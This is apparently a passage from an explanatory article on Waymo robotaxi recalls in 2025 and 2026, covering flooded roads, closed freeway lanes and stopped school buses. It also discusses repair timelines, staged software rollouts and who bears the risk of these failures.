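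Remote assistance has the same weakness. If 1,000 cars send a question at the same moment, 50 assistants who need 30 seconds per answer will take ten minutes to reach the last car. A citywide power cut could cause such a queue, and a team that has tested the service only on ordinary days will not have seen one. The power cut is therefore a missing condition for remote assistance as well as for the car.

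### Flooded roads

Waymo's recalls are an unusually detailed public record of what happens after a fleet encounters a condition it cannot handle. Companies must report safety defects to the regulator NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Waymo owns its vehicles and can change their software or permitted routes remotely, so these recalls don't require taking cars to a garage.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. In May Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles that used the same software.

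The car detected the water, so the fault seems to lie mainly in the required behaviour, meaning what the car should do after detecting water of unknown depth, rather than in a lack of flood images. The rule for choosing between errors applies here too. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a puddle, the car should stop or turn off the road once the probability of deep water reaches about 2%. To stop from 40 mph with gentle braking and half a second to react, it would also have to recognise the flood from at least about 62 metres away.

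Training data may still have played a part. The software may have judged the water to be shallow because it had learned from few deep floods. But the defect affected only higher-speed roads, so engineers may instead have considered a sudden stop there the greater danger. Waymo left the "cause" field of the report blank, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation, if either, is correct.

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' ODD, barring them from more roads and weather conditions where they might encounter flooding on a high-speed road. It enforced the new limits through maps and weather controls. NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. The published recall documents describe only the interim remedy.

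The interim limits did not keep the cars out of floods. AccuWeather reports that on 20 May a journalist in Atlanta rode in a Waymo that drove through flooded streets several times and then left her stranded. Another Waymo stalled there in water almost up to its headlights. The company then paused its service in six southern cities. It already monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather, but a flash flood can fill a low stretch of road before a citywide alert reflects it.

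Flooding stopped Waymo's service again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes cars causing traffic jams. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. These failures may differ from the one in San Antonio, because a car that stops in front of water also blocks traffic.

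### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to fix how its cars behave at freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

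In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said that his robotaxi sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

The recall report gives two causes, which may have acted separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. More images of cones and closure signs might help with the first, but the second is a decision about priorities, as in the flood. The report doesn't say how many of the 13 events had each cause, or whether the recognition failures came from missing training images, wrong labels, outdated maps or something else.

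Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed how it identifies planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software four days later.

Cars were entering closed lanes again by October. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises a later recall report, records eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars drove into roadworks on US Route 101. In another, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

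On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo also halted driverless freeway trips in its other markets and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

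The repeated failures suggest that Waymo defined the missing condition too narrowly, although the company has not published a diagnosis of the autumn incidents. A ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of police cars look very different, but all mean that traffic must keep out. If a team adds images of each kind of closure only after it has caused a problem, the car will remain unprepared for kinds that have not yet caused one. The team could instead base the requirement on the hazard, so that the car must not enter a closed lane, whatever closes it. Road crews and highway police could then list the ways they close lanes, and the team could collect data for each.

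### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the most specific explanation in any of these recalls.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. The danger at a stopped school bus came from combining the rule about staying out of a bus's way, which is usually sensible, with the new prediction method, which may have been better on average.

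Running the old and new versions on the same recordings might have revealed this fault, if the recordings included buses with children getting on or off. Counting school-bus images would not have, because the cars had recognised the bus well enough to stop. The report doesn't specify whether the new prediction method involved a newly trained network, different training data or only new code, so it is unclear whether the data were at fault.

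The first known event occurred on 22 September 2025, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and all affected cars had new software by 17 November. In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions related to the fault.

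Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because it took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, but that delay cannot explain the later violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

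One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had correctly stopped before it received the answer, so retraining its detector would not have prevented the violation. Waymo could give assistants a clearer view of the scene, or keep the car stopped if its cameras show active signals even though the assistant answered "No".

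On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. Those incidents show that the update left a serious problem unsolved, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the update, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the inquiry. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the nine school months that followed, the monthly number would have fallen from ten to about three. Nobody can calculate the actual change from NHTSA's notice, because it gives neither the incident counts nor the number of school buses the cars met.

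The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone reports it and the police act on it. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on too early. Waymo could calculate this from its recordings, and the cameras on Austin's buses would provide an independent check.

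### How fast the loop works and who bears the risk

A large fleet finds rare conditions much faster than a test programme can. If a situation arises once every ten million miles, 100 test cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week will meet it about once every two years. A fleet that covers four million miles a week will meet it about every two and a half weeks, and developers can then use one car's mistake to improve every car.

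The repairs take longer. Waymo completed its update for school buses 56 days after the first known event and its update for freeway construction zones after 79 days, but incidents continued after both. On 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies, a police officer waved a Waymo to a halt at a junction. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and it moved off and hit another car. The fault resembles the earlier example of a car that loses track of a passenger hidden behind a bus. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, 182 days after the crash.

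The number of dangerous encounters during a repair depends mostly on whether the operator restricts its cars. Suppose the fleet driving four million miles a week mishandles a situation that arises once every 100,000 miles. That would mean 40 encounters a week, or 320 during an eight-week repair. Restrictions that prevent nine out of ten of these encounters would reduce the total to 32.

Such limits lose the operator money and customers, so it may be tempted to delay them. In the school-bus case, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses picked up and dropped off children. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to. The January violation at 7:55 a.m. shows that at least one Waymo was still on the road at pick-up time.

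Operators can argue that keeping robotaxis off the road until every condition is known would lead to more deaths, since Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers. That is a strong argument for running the service, but it doesn't justify running it when and where the operator knows its cars are failing. Banning robotaxis from driving near schools for two hours a day would preserve most of the safety benefit.

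The risk often falls on people who, unlike robotaxi passengers, did not choose to use the technology, such as construction workers and schoolchildren. The Straits Times reports that in one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Developers can find some of these gaps with less risk to the public. They can run new software in the background while the old version drives, and compare their decisions. They can also release an update to a few cars first. If a fault shows up once every 100,000 miles, releasing the update to 5% of the fleet would produce two failures in the first week instead of 40. But a small release reveals a fault only if those cars encounter the conditions that trigger it. Waymo's August software did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known violation came after that.

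Staged tests can cover situations that a small release misses. Waymo tested its software with Austin's school buses in December 2025, more than two months after the first known violation. Similar tests before the August release might have revealed the fault with no children on the road.
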